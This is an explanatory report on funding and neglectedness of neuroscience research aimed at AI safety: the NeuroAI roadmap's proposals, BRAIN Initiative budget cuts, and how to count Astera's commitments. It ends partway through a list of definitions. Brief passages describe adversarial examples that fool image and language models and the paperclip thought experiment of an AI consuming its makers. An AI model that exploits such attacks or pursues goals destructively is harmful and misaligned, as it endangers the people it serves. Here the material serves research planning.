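# Funding and neglectedness of neuroscience research aimed at AI safety

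## Why anyone funds neuroscience to make AI safer

A few private funders pay for brain research because they hope it will make advanced AI less dangerous. In *Establishing a baseline*, Mesa (2025) counted about $10.5 billion in neuroscience grants in 2024 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main medical research agency. For fiscal year 2026, Congress gave $429 million to one NIH programme, the BRAIN Initiative, which funds tools and large datasets for studying the brain (Society for Neuroscience, 2026). Funders who name AI safety as a main reason for paying give far less than either sum.

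That gap may mean that almost nobody pays for the brain research AI safety needs, in which case an extra dollar would accomplish a lot. Or neuroscience, with billions to spend, may already produce most of what AI safety could use, in which case an extra dollar would add little.

### What AI safety research is, and where brains come in

AI safety researchers try to make AI systems that help people and don't harm them. Some work on law and policy. Others do technical research, looking for engineering solutions. This includes alignment, the attempt to build systems whose behaviour fits human values and intentions.

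In the roadmap *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) sort the technical problems into three categories that the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2018. Robustness means coping safely with the unexpected. Specification means getting a system to do what people mean, which often differs slightly from what they said. Assurance means checking that the system works as intended, if possible by looking inside it.

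Mineault's essay for neuroscientists in The Transmitter, *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, illustrates the robustness problem with a photograph of Mineault's dog, Marvin. An image-recognition model correctly labels Marvin a chihuahua. When carefully chosen noise, too faint for a person to notice, is added to the photograph, the model confidently labels Marvin a microwave. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. An attacker can make them without access to the model's inner workings, and they affect language models as well as vision models.

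People don't make that mistake. Someone who has never seen a pink elephant will still recognise one, and people usually work out what an ambiguous instruction was meant to achieve. They also cooperate and make laws together, and most care to some degree what happens to others. Mineault and colleagues argue that these abilities come partly from the structure of the brain, which evolution shaped so that humans could learn from a society and live in one. If neuroscientists could find out what constrains human behaviour and how neurons implement those constraints, engineers might be able to build something similar into AI.

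The obvious objection to modelling AI on the brain is that humans are not very safe. They fight wars and favour their own relatives, and their judgement is easy to manipulate. Mineault and colleagues accept this and propose copying the reliable senses and the capacity to understand other minds, but not the aggression. This assumes the good traits can be separated from the bad ones. They also concede that some ways of copying the brain could increase the risk from AI.

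### The roadmap's eight proposals

The roadmap has fifteen authors. The first three, Patrick Mineault, Niccolò Zanichelli and Joanne Peng, list the Amaranth Foundation among their affiliations, and the others come from universities, research institutes and nonprofit technology groups. Amaranth, a philanthropic organisation that funds longevity research and neuroscience, released the first version in November 2024 with seven proposals. The version revised in April 2025 has eight:

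1. Find out what makes animal senses so hard to fool. Researchers would train an artificial neural network to predict how real neurons respond to sights or sounds, study where its robustness comes from, and build that into AI. A typical network of this kind learns from thousands of photographs, each paired with the responses of thousands of neurons in the visual cortex of mice.

2. Simulate a whole animal, body included, by training a model on recordings of its brain activity and behaviour. One group trained a network to move a simulated rat's body the way real rats move, and the activity inside the network came to resemble activity in the real rats' movement circuits.

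3. Simulate a brain from the bottom up, neuron by neuron, using a map of its wiring (a connectome). Researchers have done this in simplified form for the fruit fly, and their simulation reproduces feeding and grooming behaviour. The hope is that a human version would bring human values with it.

4. Write formal models of human thought, built from separate modules that engineers can inspect one at a time. Such a model might include the expectation that objects go on existing when out of sight, which helps people to explore their surroundings safely.

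5. Train AI on brain recordings, in addition to what people write and do. In one experiment, researchers adjusted speech models using brain scans of people listening to stories, and the models improved at tasks that depend on meaning. (The tasks tested language, not safety.)

6. Train AI in stages that follow the order of evolution, with basic perception and movement first and abstract reasoning last. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory who wrote this part, gives the example of a vision system that labels a cow on sand as a camel because it relies too much on the background. Animals evolved to pick out predators and prey against any background, and Zador expects that a system trained in the same order would avoid such errors.

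7. Work out the brain's loss functions, the measures of success that guide its learning, and give AI the desirable ones. Water stops being rewarding once a thirsty person has drunk enough. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI with orders to make paper clips turns everything into paper clips, including its makers; if its reward tailed off the way thirst does, it would have less and less reason to continue.

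8. Use neuroscientists' methods to see how AI systems work inside. Researchers found units in an image-recognition network that seemed to respond to curves, then tested them with curves of different angles and bends and plotted the responses. Physiologists have long studied cells in the visual cortex in much the same way.

Several of these proposals need data that nobody has yet, so pursuing them for AI safety means funding neuroscience. Mineault and colleagues estimate that the number of neurons researchers can record at once with electrodes doubles about every 5.2 years. They believe enough funding and a concerted effort could cut this to two years. The cost of mapping a brain's wiring depends heavily on the tool. Extrapolating from an earlier cost study, they estimate that a complete map of one human brain made with electron microscopes would cost $20 trillion to $59 trillion. For a mouse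 brain, they cite an estimate that newer optical methods could lower the cost to about $7 million, plus $10 million for equipment, if those methods remove the need for human proofreading.

They want purpose-built organisations to develop the large tools and datasets, and ordinary university labs to do other work, such as improving methods for interpreting AI models. They also point out that the tools would speed up neuroscience in general, so funding them would be useful even if it did little for AI safety.

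The roadmap is partly a pitch to AI safety funders, one of its two intended audiences, and some of its authors work at organisations that could receive the money. One is at E11 Bio, which is developing cheaper ways to map brain circuits. Mineault's essay cites E11 Bio as an example of what new funding structures can do. But Amaranth isn't the only organisation interested in this work. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies, invites proposals for rough, functional brain emulations, for training AI on neural data, and for using neuroscience methods to make AI more transparent.

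### Who pays for neuroscience

Legislatures allocate much of the money for neuroscience. In the United States, Congress sets NIH's budget each year, and NIH's institutes award grants to researchers. Mesa found that universities received roughly 80 percent of NIH's neuroscience funding between 2008 and 2024.

Private money reaches researchers by more routes. Inside Philanthropy's *Neuroscience Research Grants* (2023) covers wealthy donors, private and community foundations, and corporations. Much of what they give goes first to patient advocacy groups, which pass some of it on to researchers. Universities also contribute their own money, especially to help new professors set up labs. A single lab may draw on several of these sources. López Lloreda (2025), in *Which sources fund your neuroscience research*, surveyed lab heads about how their budgets were split among these sources, when US agencies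 had cancelled grants and researchers were relying more on philanthropy.

Public and philanthropic grants differ most in purpose. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* presents the programme as a way to understand healthy and disordered brains and so work towards precise treatments for brain disorders. The selection process serves that kind of aim. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a group of mostly non-government scientists first rates each application on scientific and technical merit. An institute's advisory council then weighs merit against other considerations, such as the agency's priorities, and the institute's director makes the final decision. Mentioning AI safety in an application will count for little unless the agency has made it a priority.

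A philanthropist can make AI safety the goal of a grant. They can also back unusual kinds of organisation, such as the "focused research organisations" that Mineault's essay praises, which each build one badly needed tool and aren't run like a professor's lab.

The R01, NIH's best-known type of grant, supports a defined research project under a lead scientist. The average award in this class was about $664,000 in fiscal year 2025 (NIH, 2026), and 13 percent of applications succeeded, down from 21.6 percent two years earlier. These figures cover all of NIH's fields, not just neuroscience.

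Private grants have no standard size. A rich donor can give many times the amount of an R01, but many non-government grants are seed money, which pays for early results that researchers can take to a bigger funder. For example, the *AI and Neuroscience Grants* from Stanford's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute offer up to $125,000 for one year. They are open to Stanford researchers and have no particular safety aim. Applicants have a better chance if they can argue that early results will attract further support from elsewhere.

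Public money is also slow. NIAID, the NIH institute for allergy and infectious diseases, tells applicants who succeed on the first try to expect an award between 8 and 20 months after the deadline. Rejection can take longer. NIH (2026) generally notifies unsuccessful applicants about 14 months after the advisory council meeting, which comes months after the deadline. Some AI safety funders advertise speed instead. In *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the grantmaker EA Funds promises money that is "early-stage, fast, and tolerant of failure". That fund covers AI safety and governance in general, so it is only an example of how such funders give. Speed also has a drawback, since months of outside review presumably catch some bad ideas.

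### The marginal dollar

A donor deciding whether to add money to this research needs to think about the marginal dollar, which is the next dollar given. Its value can differ a lot from that of the average dollar already spent.

Suppose ten projects cost $1 million each, and a funder with $8 million pays for the eight it ranks highest. Another $1 million would go to the ninth. That money would do nearly as much good as the last million if the ninth project is nearly as good as the eighth, but if the ninth is poor, a donor who judged by the record of the first eight would overpay. The marginal dollar can also be worth more than the average one. For example, a lab that has raised $900,000 towards a $1 million microscope needs the last $100,000 before the rest is of any use.

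Some AI safety funders use this idea to choose grants. For the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, the donor Jaan Tallinn and a group of recommenders numerically estimated the marginal utility of a grant to each organisation, meaning how much good additional money would do there. The recommended amounts were based on those estimates, which are still guesses.

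The effect of an extra dollar for neuroscience depends heavily on who gives it. If Congress gave NIH slightly more, the money would go to applications that had just missed the cut, which might concern epilepsy or have nothing to do with the brain. A donor worried about AI can choose which experiment to fund. Mineault and colleagues, for instance, say that progress on robust vision is held up because too few researchers have measured how real neurons respond to adversarial examples, and a safety funder could pay for those measurements.

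## How much is spent on neuroscience, and the cuts to the BRAIN Initiative

The BRAIN Initiative pays for the kind of tools and data that several of the roadmap's proposals need, but its funding from Congress fell by more than half, from $680 million in fiscal year (FY) 2023 to $321 million in FY 2025. NIH's whole budget fell by about 1 percent over the same period.

The figures below are in millions of dollars. Those up to FY2025 come from the NIH BRAIN Initiative, and the FY2026 row comes from *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill*, a letter from the Society for Neuroscience to its members. The last row shows what funding would be if Congress left the base unchanged.

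| Fiscal year | Base funding | Cures Act funding | Total | Change on year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 468 | 152 | 620 | |
| 2023 | 230 | 450 | 680 | +10% |
| 2024 | 230 | 172 | 402 | −41% |
| 2025 | 230 | 91 | 321 | −20% |
| 2026 | 234 | 195 | 429 | +34% |
| 2027, if the base stays flat | 234 | 0 | 234 | −45% |

### Why the total fell

BRAIN has two sources of funding. Congress sets the base funding each year in the budgets of ten NIH institutes and centres. The Cures Act funding follows a schedule that Congress fixed in 2016, and the Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2026) lists the amounts. The schedule totals $1.51 billion over ten years, starting with $10 million in FY2017. The yearly amount stayed at or below $152 million until FY2023, when it rose to $450 million, about 30 percent of the ten-year total. It fell to $172 million in FY2024.

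When the $450 million in Cures funding arrived, Congress cut BRAIN's base funding by $238 million, about half. BRAIN's total still rose by $60 million, but Congress had replaced money that it usually renews with money that was due to decline. In FY2024 the Cures funding fell by $278 million, as scheduled. Congress left the base at $230 million, so BRAIN's total fell by the same $278 million.

Budget rules may explain why Cures Act money replaced some base funding. Cures Act money doesn't count against the limits Congress sets on discretionary spending, the part of the budget it decides each year, so every base dollar replaced left room under those limits for other spending.

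Suppose Congress had kept the base at $468 million throughout. BRAIN would have had $918 million in FY2023, $640 million in FY2024, $559 million in FY2025 and $663 million in FY2026. The drop in FY2024 would still have been steep, but BRAIN would have come out of it with more than it had in FY2022. (Congress would probably not have let the programme grow by half in a single year, so this is a generous comparison.)

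The yearly totals are what Congress provided, which can differ from what laboratories received. NIH has to commit most of its annual funding within the year, but Cures Act money stays available until NIH spends it, so BRAIN could legally save part of its peak FY2023 funding for later.

In the FY2025 negotiations, the Senate asked for enough money to return BRAIN to its FY2023 level. The House left that money out of its bill, a full-year continuing resolution that mostly carried on the previous year's budget and became law in March 2025. Every NIH account stayed level except the one that holds the Cures Act money, which Congress lowered to match the schedule.

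*U.S. BRAIN Initiative set to lose $81 million this year* (Askham, 2025) quoted Cory Miller, a psychology professor at the University of California, San Diego, who expected the cumulative loss to reach roughly $1 billion by 2026. That is about right if the baseline is FY2023, the programme's best year, because BRAIN got $888 million less from FY2024 to FY2026 than it would have at the FY2023 level. Against the FY2022 total of $620 million, the shortfall from FY2023 to FY2026 is $648 million.

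BRAIN's increase in FY2026 was mostly automatic. Of the $108 million it gained, $104 million was scheduled Cures money, and Congress newly added only $4 million. In the same law, Congress added $100 million for research on Alzheimer's disease and related dementias, as Skinner reported for the technology-policy group SSTI. BRAIN's supporters had feared much worse, because President Trump had asked Congress to cut NIH by about 40 percent. In The Transmitter's *Neuroscience, BRAIN Initiative gain budget in ‘bad’ NIH funding bill* (2026), the budget analyst Alessandra Zimmermann said that in most years nobody would celebrate NIH's modest increase.

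BRAIN's FY2026 budget was 37 percent below its FY2023 peak in nominal dollars, and about 42 percent below after adjusting for inflation with the biomedical research price index that the Congressional Research Service uses.

### What happens in fiscal year 2027

The Cures Act funding schedule ended with FY2026, on 30 September 2026. If Congress keeps the base at $234 million and adds nothing, BRAIN's budget will fall by $195 million in one year, to 45 percent below its FY2026 level and 66 percent below its FY2023 level.

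The end date had been in the law since 2016, so it surprised no one. The NIH BRAIN Initiative says publicly that it will keep funding research afterward as long as Congress provides base funding, on whatever scale the money allows.

In spring 2026, 150 organisations asked Congress for $468 million for BRAIN, The Transmitter reported in *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative*. That equals BRAIN's base funding in FY2022 and is exactly twice its current base. It would more than replace the lost Cures money, leaving BRAIN's funding 9 percent above its FY2026 level. The American Brain Coalition, which coordinated the letter, made a medical case for the request. Jennifer French, the coalition's board chair, told The Transmitter that today's research turns into tomorrow's treatments.

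The base Congress chooses for FY2027 will probably affect funding beyond that year. Congress cut the base to $230 million in FY2023, kept it there for two more years, and then added $4 million. A new base of either $468 million or $234 million might last similarly.

The House Appropriations Committee approved its FY2027 bill on 9 June 2026. According to the *Analysis of the FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026) by COSSA, an association of social science organisations, the committee rejected the President's proposal to cut NIH's budget by more than 10 percent and instead approved a $100 million increase, to $47.3 billion. The committee's Democrats point out that the bill contains no Cures Act money.

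The committee added more ordinary funding than the $100 million increase suggests. NIH's FY2026 total included $226 million of Cures money ($195 million for BRAIN and $31 million for a precision medicine programme). To raise the total by $100 million without that money, the committee had to add roughly $326 million of ordinary funding. About $110 million of that would go to the National Cancer Institute and $62 million to the National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke (NINDS), one of BRAIN's main contributors.

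COSSA breaks the bill down by institute and doesn't give a separate figure for BRAIN. Only one of the ten institutes and centres that contribute to BRAIN, the neurology institute, would get an increase, of $62 million. If it spent all of that on BRAIN and the other nine contributed what they do now, BRAIN would have $296 million, still 31 percent less than in FY2026. To reach $468 million, the institutes would have to take about $172 million from their other work.

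The bill may not become law in this form. Christiansen and Flaherty (2026) reported in *CCTS Newsletter Copy* that it left the committee on a party-line vote, which made its passage in the House uncertain.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own version on 16 November. For most civilian research agencies, the Senate's figures are close to FY2026 levels, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. That is good news for NIH as a whole, but NIH's total could stay level while the $195 million that used to go to BRAIN goes to other research.

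Congress had not settled NIH's funding when the fiscal year began on 1 October, so NIH has been running on a continuing resolution that expires on 11 December 2026. As of 19 November, the two chambers were still negotiating both the funding levels and the conditions attached to them. Congress could extend the resolution, perhaps for the rest of the year. But an extension might not preserve BRAIN's Cures money, because the full-year resolution for FY2025 protected almost everything at NIH except the Cures account.

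### BRAIN beside the rest of NIH

BRAIN is a small part of NIH's spending on neuroscience. Its $402 million in FY2024 equaled about 4 percent of the $10.5 billion in neuroscience grants that Mesa counted for that year, and the $278 million it lost that year equaled less than 3 percent.

Totals like Mesa's depend on what counts as neuroscience. NIH publishes its spending by research category, including "neurosciences", but the categories overlap. A study of memory loss could count towards neurosciences, ageing and dementia, so adding the three together could count the same money three times.

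Institute budgets avoid that problem, but they leave out a lot of brain research. The neurology institute and the National Institute of Mental Health together had just under $5 billion in FY2024, including Cures money, so more than half of the neuroscience funding that Mesa counted must have come from elsewhere in NIH. The National Institute on Aging is an obvious source, because it pays for much of the work on dementia. For FY2026, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Labor, Health and Human Services, Education and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2026* puts research on Alzheimer's and related dementias at $3.9 billion, about nine times BRAIN's budget.

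The next table gives the budgets of five institutes that fund brain research, in millions of dollars. The Congressional Research Service lists Cures money separately, but the figures here include each institute's share. BRAIN's base funding is already in the institutes' budgets, so adding BRAIN's total to theirs would count that funding twice.

| Institute | FY2024 | FY2025 | FY2026 | House bill, FY2027 |
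|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurological Disorders and Stroke | 2,685 | 2,645 | 2,902 | 2,867 |
| Mental Health | 2,278 | 2,237 | 2,287 | 2,190 |
| Aging | 4,512 | 4,512 | 4,518 | 4,518 |
| Drug Abuse | 1,663 | 1,663 | 1,663 | 1,663 |
| Eye | 896 | 896 | 897 | 897 |

BRAIN's budget fell by 20 percent in FY2025, while the neurology and mental health institutes each lost less than 2 percent and the other three lost nothing. The neurology institute's budget rose sharply in FY2026, partly because Congress transferred money for research on the nerve disease ALS to it from the NIH director's office.

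Leaving out the Cures money can also give the wrong idea of how a budget is changing. Under the House bill, the neurology institute's own appropriation would rise by 2.2 percent in FY2027, but the institute would lose its half of BRAIN's Cures money, $97.5 million, leaving its total budget down about 1 percent. The mental health institute would lose the same amount with nothing to replace it, a fall of 4 percent. The Transmitter reported that the mental health institute's budget dropped from $2.27 billion to $2.19 billion in FY2026, but the first figure seems to include Cures money and the second doesn't. Counted the same way in both years, the institute's budget hardly changed.

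From FY2023 to FY2026, BRAIN's budget fell by 37 percent and NIH's by 0.4 percent. After inflation, NIH's FY2026 budget bought about 9 percent less research than its FY2023 budget had. Neuroscience has probably shared in that gradual decline, but it has not lost anything close to a third of its NIH funding.

Payments to scientists can fluctuate even when the budget is steady. Between February and June 2025, NIH committed $8 billion less than in the same months of 2024, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. By the end of September, NIH had committed almost all of its money. But it made far fewer new neuroscience awards that year, partly because it paid for more grants several years in advance.

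### Other agencies, other countries and private donors

The National Science Foundation (NSF) also funds neuroscience and the study of thought and behaviour, but only a small part of its $8.75 billion budget for FY2026 goes to brain research. For FY2027 the President requested about $3.96 billion, a cut of 55 percent, and proposed closing the NSF's directorate for social, behavioural and economic sciences. The House committee settled on $7 billion, while Senate appropriators proposed $8.83 billion and rejected the closure.

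Some of the damage may happen before a budget passes. *Future unclear for U.S. federal funding of cognitive science* (The Transmitter, August 2026) reported that NSF had issued no new calls for proposals for that directorate and hadn't replaced the programme officers who were leaving. Cognitive science is close to the roadmap's fourth proposal, formal models of human thought, so a lasting funding gap could matter to AI safety even though the sums are small by NIH's standards.

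Military funding for research on traumatic brain injury has shrunk since 2025, according to Roll Call's *Defense funding to research troops’ brain injuries shrank since 2025* (2026). The Pentagon estimates that more than half a million US service members have had such an injury this century.

Other governments have also funded large brain programmes. The European Union's Human Brain Project ran from 2013 to 2023 and cost about €607 million, including contributions from its partners. China's programme began in 2021 with roughly 5 billion yuan (about $750 million) for its first five years. Japan's Brain/MINDS project, which began in 2014 and mapped the brains of marmosets, received a few billion yen a year, or tens of millions of dollars. The UK has no programme on that scale, but its Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which backs risky projects, has committed £69 million to new ways of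 interfacing with the brain.

Averaged over the years they cover, these four programmes come to less than $300 million a year, which is less than BRAIN received in its worst recent year. That doesn't mean other countries neglect brain research, because these programmes, like BRAIN, are special projects on top of ordinary grants, which provide most of the money.

Private donors can match these programmes in size. The Allen Institute, a research organisation founded by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, has a $400 million programme on brain disease. That is nearly as much as Congress gave BRAIN for FY2026, although programmes of this kind run for more than a year. Spread over ten years, it would come to $40 million a year, about a fifth of the Cures Act funding that BRAIN is losing.

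### Is $20 billion a year a good estimate?

A 2022 estimate made for philanthropists interested in neurotechnology put total spending on neuroscience at about $20 billion a year, including about $4 billion on non-drug technologies for observing or influencing the brain and spinal cord.

NIH alone would account for about half of the $20 billion. Mesa's count was $10.5 billion for 2024, and NIH's total budget was about 5 percent smaller in 2022, so about $10 billion seems reasonable for that year. That leaves about $10 billion for the rest of the US government, every other country and all private funders.

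The foreign programmes give a rough check on the remainder. BRAIN is about 4 percent of NIH's neuroscience spending. If the programmes in Europe, China, Japan and the UK were also about 4 percent of what those places spend, their combined neuroscience funding would be around $7 billion a year. The share need not be the same everywhere, and it could easily be off by a factor of two. But adding NSF, the US military, charities and the countries left out brings the total close enough to $10 billion that the estimate looks sensible for public and charitable research.

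That figure is much too low if it is meant to include industry. Drug companies worldwide spend well over $200 billion a year on research and development. If only a tenth of that went to disorders of the brain and nervous system, it would add $20 billion or more. Much of the industry money pays for clinical trials, which are expensive and mostly test whether a particular drug works. A trial of a new migraine drug is neuroscience in the broad sense, but it is unlikely to show an AI researcher much about how the brain learns or represents the world.

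Public and charitable funding for neuroscience is roughly $20 billion, and the total may be closer to $40 billion once companies are included. The $195 million that the BRAIN Initiative stands to lose in FY2027 is about 1 percent of the smaller figure and half a percent of the larger one.

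## Which spending counts as safety-motivated

Nobody publishes a total for neuroscience meant to make AI safer, so anyone who wants one has to decide grant by grant what to include. The Astera Institute has promised money for mixed reasons, and counting that money could raise the total by as much as $160 million a year.

### Three tests

Whether a project counts could depend on why the funder paid for it (the reason test), whether the research bears on AI safety (the content test), or whether anyone used the results to make AI safer (the use test). These tests often give different results.

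Byrnes (2025), in *My AGI safety research*, describes spending a week on heritability after reading a book about nature and nurture. Steven Byrnes is a physicist whom Astera pays to work on AI safety, so the week passes the reason test. But heritability has no obvious connection to AI, and a reviewer would probably have failed it on content. (Byrnes admits that it may not sound relevant, but says the work turned out to be useful.)

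A project can also study something relevant to AI safety but be funded for another reason. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast interview *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)*, Byrnes said that it matters a lot for safety how the hypothalamus and brainstem give rise to compassion and norm-following. If NIH paid for a study of those circuits in mice because it might lead to a treatment for autism, the study would pass the content test but fail the reason test.

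AI researchers studied curve-detecting units with methods from earlier physiologists, who were only trying to understand vision. The physiologists' work passes the use test, but its funders weren't thinking about AI safety, and no reviewer at the time could have called it relevant.

Relevant research may also go unused. In The Transmitter, Mineault hoped that neuroscientists would work out how the brain resists adversarial examples and that engineers would apply the answer to AI systems. Neuroscientists could find the answer, but engineers might never apply it.

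The use test doesn't work for counting this year's spending, because the uses may be decades away. Reviewers can apply the content test immediately, but they won't agree on the answers. Byrnes remarks that practically everyone working on safe artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do tasks as well as humans) thinks many of the others' projects would make things worse if those projects succeeded. The reason test is easier to apply because funders usually publish their reasons, but funders can easily mention safety and may do so because their audience likes to hear it.

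Safety-motivated neuroscience is brain research whose funder gives reducing risks from advanced AI as a main reason for paying for it (the reason test). Safety-relevant neuroscience is brain research whose results could help make AI safer, whatever the funder's reason (the content test). The use test is still a good way to check, years later, whether people judged relevance correctly.

### The Astera Institute

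Astera is a nonprofit that mostly runs its own research programmes. Jed McCaleb, who founded the cryptocurrency projects Ripple and Stellar, set it up in 2020 with Seemay Chou, a former biology professor.

Astera announced in December 2025 that it would spend more than $600 million over ten years on a neuroscience programme led by Doris Tsao, who is known for work on how the brain recognises faces and objects. Tsao's team plans to record neural activity on a large scale, work out what it represents, and then test its theory by writing new patterns of activity into the brain. The stated aim is to understand how the brain produces conscious experience, cognition and intelligent behaviour.

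Astera listed three kinds of work that could follow from this: new ways of building and steering AI, a theory of conscious experience, and brain interfaces such as a visual prosthesis for blind people. Astera listed AI first and hopes that AI based on the brain would be far more efficient and "naturally aligned with human cognition", but the announcement never mentions safety.

The second commitment came in February, when McCaleb (2026), in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, promised over $1 billion in the coming decade towards "safe, efficient and aligned AGI". George, who came from Google DeepMind, leads the work. McCaleb gave two reasons for looking to the brain. The first was that current AI systems lack human abilities such as long-range planning and learning from a handful of examples. The second was that nobody yet knows how to keep an AI's goals in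 line with human values in situations it wasn't trained for, or how to tell reliably why it makes its decisions.

Astera's $1 billion is probably separate from the earlier $600 million. According to QOSHE's *This Crypto Billionaire Wants To Use The Human Brain As A Blueprint* (2026), a repost of a Forbes article, the neuroscience money is on top of the AGI money, which brings the total to at least $1.6 billion, or $160 million a year. The $1 billion could still include the $600 million, because McCaleb wrote that Astera would "continue" to support the effort with it and described the neuroscience and AGI programmes as tightly integrated.

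Astera's web pages don't make clear what the money is for. *Charting a path in a world with thinking machines*, the overview of its neuroscience and AI work, includes a warning that AI could destroy what humans care about, but its stated goal is to help humans change so that they stay relevant, which isn't the same as making AI safe. Astera says on its homepage that the research should help it engineer "safe and successful" general intelligence. The AGI programme's page, *Neuro-AI*, is about efficiency, learning and planning, and Astera says there that the team measures its progress on tasks where humans still do much better than AI. The page doesn't mention safety, although another version online in April 2026 briefly mentioned "safe and successful AGI".

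Astera also has a separate safety effort. Its largest part is Simplex, a group developing a theory of how artificial and biological networks organise information internally, and building tools to find the structures behind an AI model's abilities. On its *AI Safety* page, Astera argues more broadly that understanding intelligence itself contributes to safety, because if one brain-like approach turned out to be much more or less risky than the others, AI developers could change course.

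The best argument for counting all of the money is that understanding intelligence makes AI safer. If so, every one of Tsao's experiments is partly a safety experiment, and there is no sensible place to draw a line. McCaleb seems to believe something like this. QOSHE quotes him as saying that people would have a better chance of understanding AI that worked more like the human brain. But almost anyone building AI can offer a reason of this kind. The leading AI companies also say they want their systems to be safe, and nobody counts their whole budgets as safety spending.

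There is a reasonable case for counting none of Astera's spending as safety-motivated neuroscience funding. Astera used the words "safe" and "aligned" about its AGI commitment, but that money mostly pays for engineers to build AI systems, not for brain research. Its neuroscience commitment pays for brain research, but Astera announced it without mentioning safety. Astera also has a separate safety effort, which it would need less if it saw all its work as safety work.

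If only part of the money counts, a crude way to choose the fraction is to divide the money equally among the funder's aims. Astera hopes its neuroscience will lead to three kinds of work, one of which is building and steering AI, so a third of that commitment would count, or $20 million a year. Half of the AGI money would count, since safety is one of McCaleb's two reasons for it. The table shows what each choice adds to an annual total, in millions of dollars.

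| Choice | From the neuroscience commitment | From the AGI commitment | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of both | 60 | 100 | 160 |
| Part of both | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| All of the neuroscience only | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Part of the neuroscience only | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose all the other funders together gave $10 million a year (an invented figure). Counting all of Astera's spending would raise the total to $170 million, 94 percent of it from Astera. The larger total would mostly reflect one billionaire's plans, so it would not be evidence that many funders care about this research.

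Counting a third of Astera's $600 million as safety-motivated neuroscience best fits its stated goals. Steering AI is first on its list, so some of the money should count, but the other two goals are a theory of consciousness and a treatment for blindness. The fraction is still a guess, because Astera hasn't said how it will divide the money and one set of recordings might serve all three goals.

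The annual figures are also averages of ten-year promises, and actual spending may start much lower. George hoped to grow the AGI lab to 30 researchers in 2026, and 30 people seem unlikely to spend $100 million a year unless most of it goes on computing. A job-board summary of Astera's chief operations officer vacancy gives $50 million to $100 million a year for the Obelisk programme. That is the right order of magnitude, but the summary seems to mix up the neuroscience programme and Obelisk, which is Astera's name for its AGI research.

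### Easier cases

Publicly funded brain mapping is safety-relevant because several of the roadmap's proposals depend on it. But NIH funds it for medical reasons, so none of that money counts as safety-motivated. If a donor worried about AI added $1 million to a $20 million mapping project, only the $1 million would count.

The same scientist can have several kinds of funder. Randy O'Reilly, who builds computer models of learning in the hippocampus, the prefrontal cortex and other brain areas, has received money from NIH, NSF, and US military and intelligence agencies. O'Reilly is also a fellow of Astera, which typically supports its fellows for several years. Astera's description of O'Reilly's research doesn't mention AI safety, so the fellowship doesn't count as safety-motivated either, at least on that description.

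Some supporters of brain-implant companies care about AI risk. *Phase Lock* (Pugnet, 2026), a manifesto on brain-computer interfaces, presents the technology as a way to preserve human agency in the age of AI and includes a section on alignment. Implants could conceivably help with safety. For instance, recordings of people making moral judgements might tell AI developers more about human values than surveys do. But the companies' money comes from investors, most of whom presumably want a profitable product, so it doesn't count as safety-motivated even if the founder is very worried about AI.

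Charities that buy shares are an exception. Astera regards grants and investments as a continuum, because investments sometimes return money it can reuse for charitable purposes. If a charity bought a stake in an implant company mainly to reduce risks from AI, its stake should count, but the other investors' money should not.

Whole brain emulation, the neuron-by-neuron simulation in the roadmap's third proposal, appeals to some people as a route to safer AI and to others because they hope to outlive their bodies. If a safety donor and a longevity donor funded the same emulation project, only the safety donor's share would be safety-motivated. Amaranth is interested in both longevity and AI safety, so the subject of one of its grants isn't enough to show why it made the grant.

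Byrnes learned neuroscience from textbooks in order to work on AI safety, and runs no experiments. Byrnes expects that somebody will eventually reverse-engineer or reinvent the learning algorithm of the human cortex and use it to build AGI. In that scenario, the programmers will have to write a reward function, the code that determines which outcomes the system learns to pursue, and they won't know what to put in it. Byrnes hopes to have an answer ready, perhaps based on the drives behind human kindness. Byrnes was still working from this scenario in December 2026 (Byrnes 2026, *My AGI safety research*).

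Byrnes's Astera fellowship counts, though one researcher's support hardly affects the total. Strictly speaking, only the 2024 money paid for brain research. Byrnes worked mostly on how the brain might produce social instincts that year, and in 2025 tried to turn the results into a technical plan for alignment. But Astera describes the fellowship as AI safety research done mostly by thinking about neuroscience and algorithms, and using that description is simpler than auditing one person's time.

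Byrnes once looked for evidence that mice or rats feel spite, in the sense of going out of their way to make another animal miserable. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Byrnes said that a brief search had found evidence of compassion but none of spite, and that perhaps nobody had measured it. If a donor paid a lab to test for spite because the answer might help with reward functions, that would be safety-motivated neuroscience, even though it would look like any other study of animal behaviour.

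Byrnes's view of which brain research matters would also change how Astera's larger programmes score on content. He separates the parts of the brain that learn, including the cortex, from the hypothalamus and brainstem, which contain innate drives. He considers research on the drives important for safety and not much use for building AGI. Tsao's programme starts from perception, which depends largely on the cortex. By Byrnes's standard, it is less relevant to safety than an NIH study of the mouse hypothalamus, and it might even help speed up AGI. McCaleb, who funds both Tsao and Byrnes, evidently takes a wider view of what is relevant.

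### Narrow, middle and broad definitions

The three definitions below count money according to who pays. They spread a multi-year commitment evenly over its term, count money once if one funder passes it to another, and exclude investments made for profit. "Brain research" means collecting data about brains, building tools to do so, or trying to explain how brains work, with or without experiments. All three totals exclude public brain mapping and ordinary investment in implant companies.

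- Narrow: count the full amount of a grant or programme if it pays for brain research and the funder's public description of it gives reducing risks from advanced AI as the main purpose. Otherwise count nothing. This includes Byrnes's fellowship and excludes both of Astera's large commitments.

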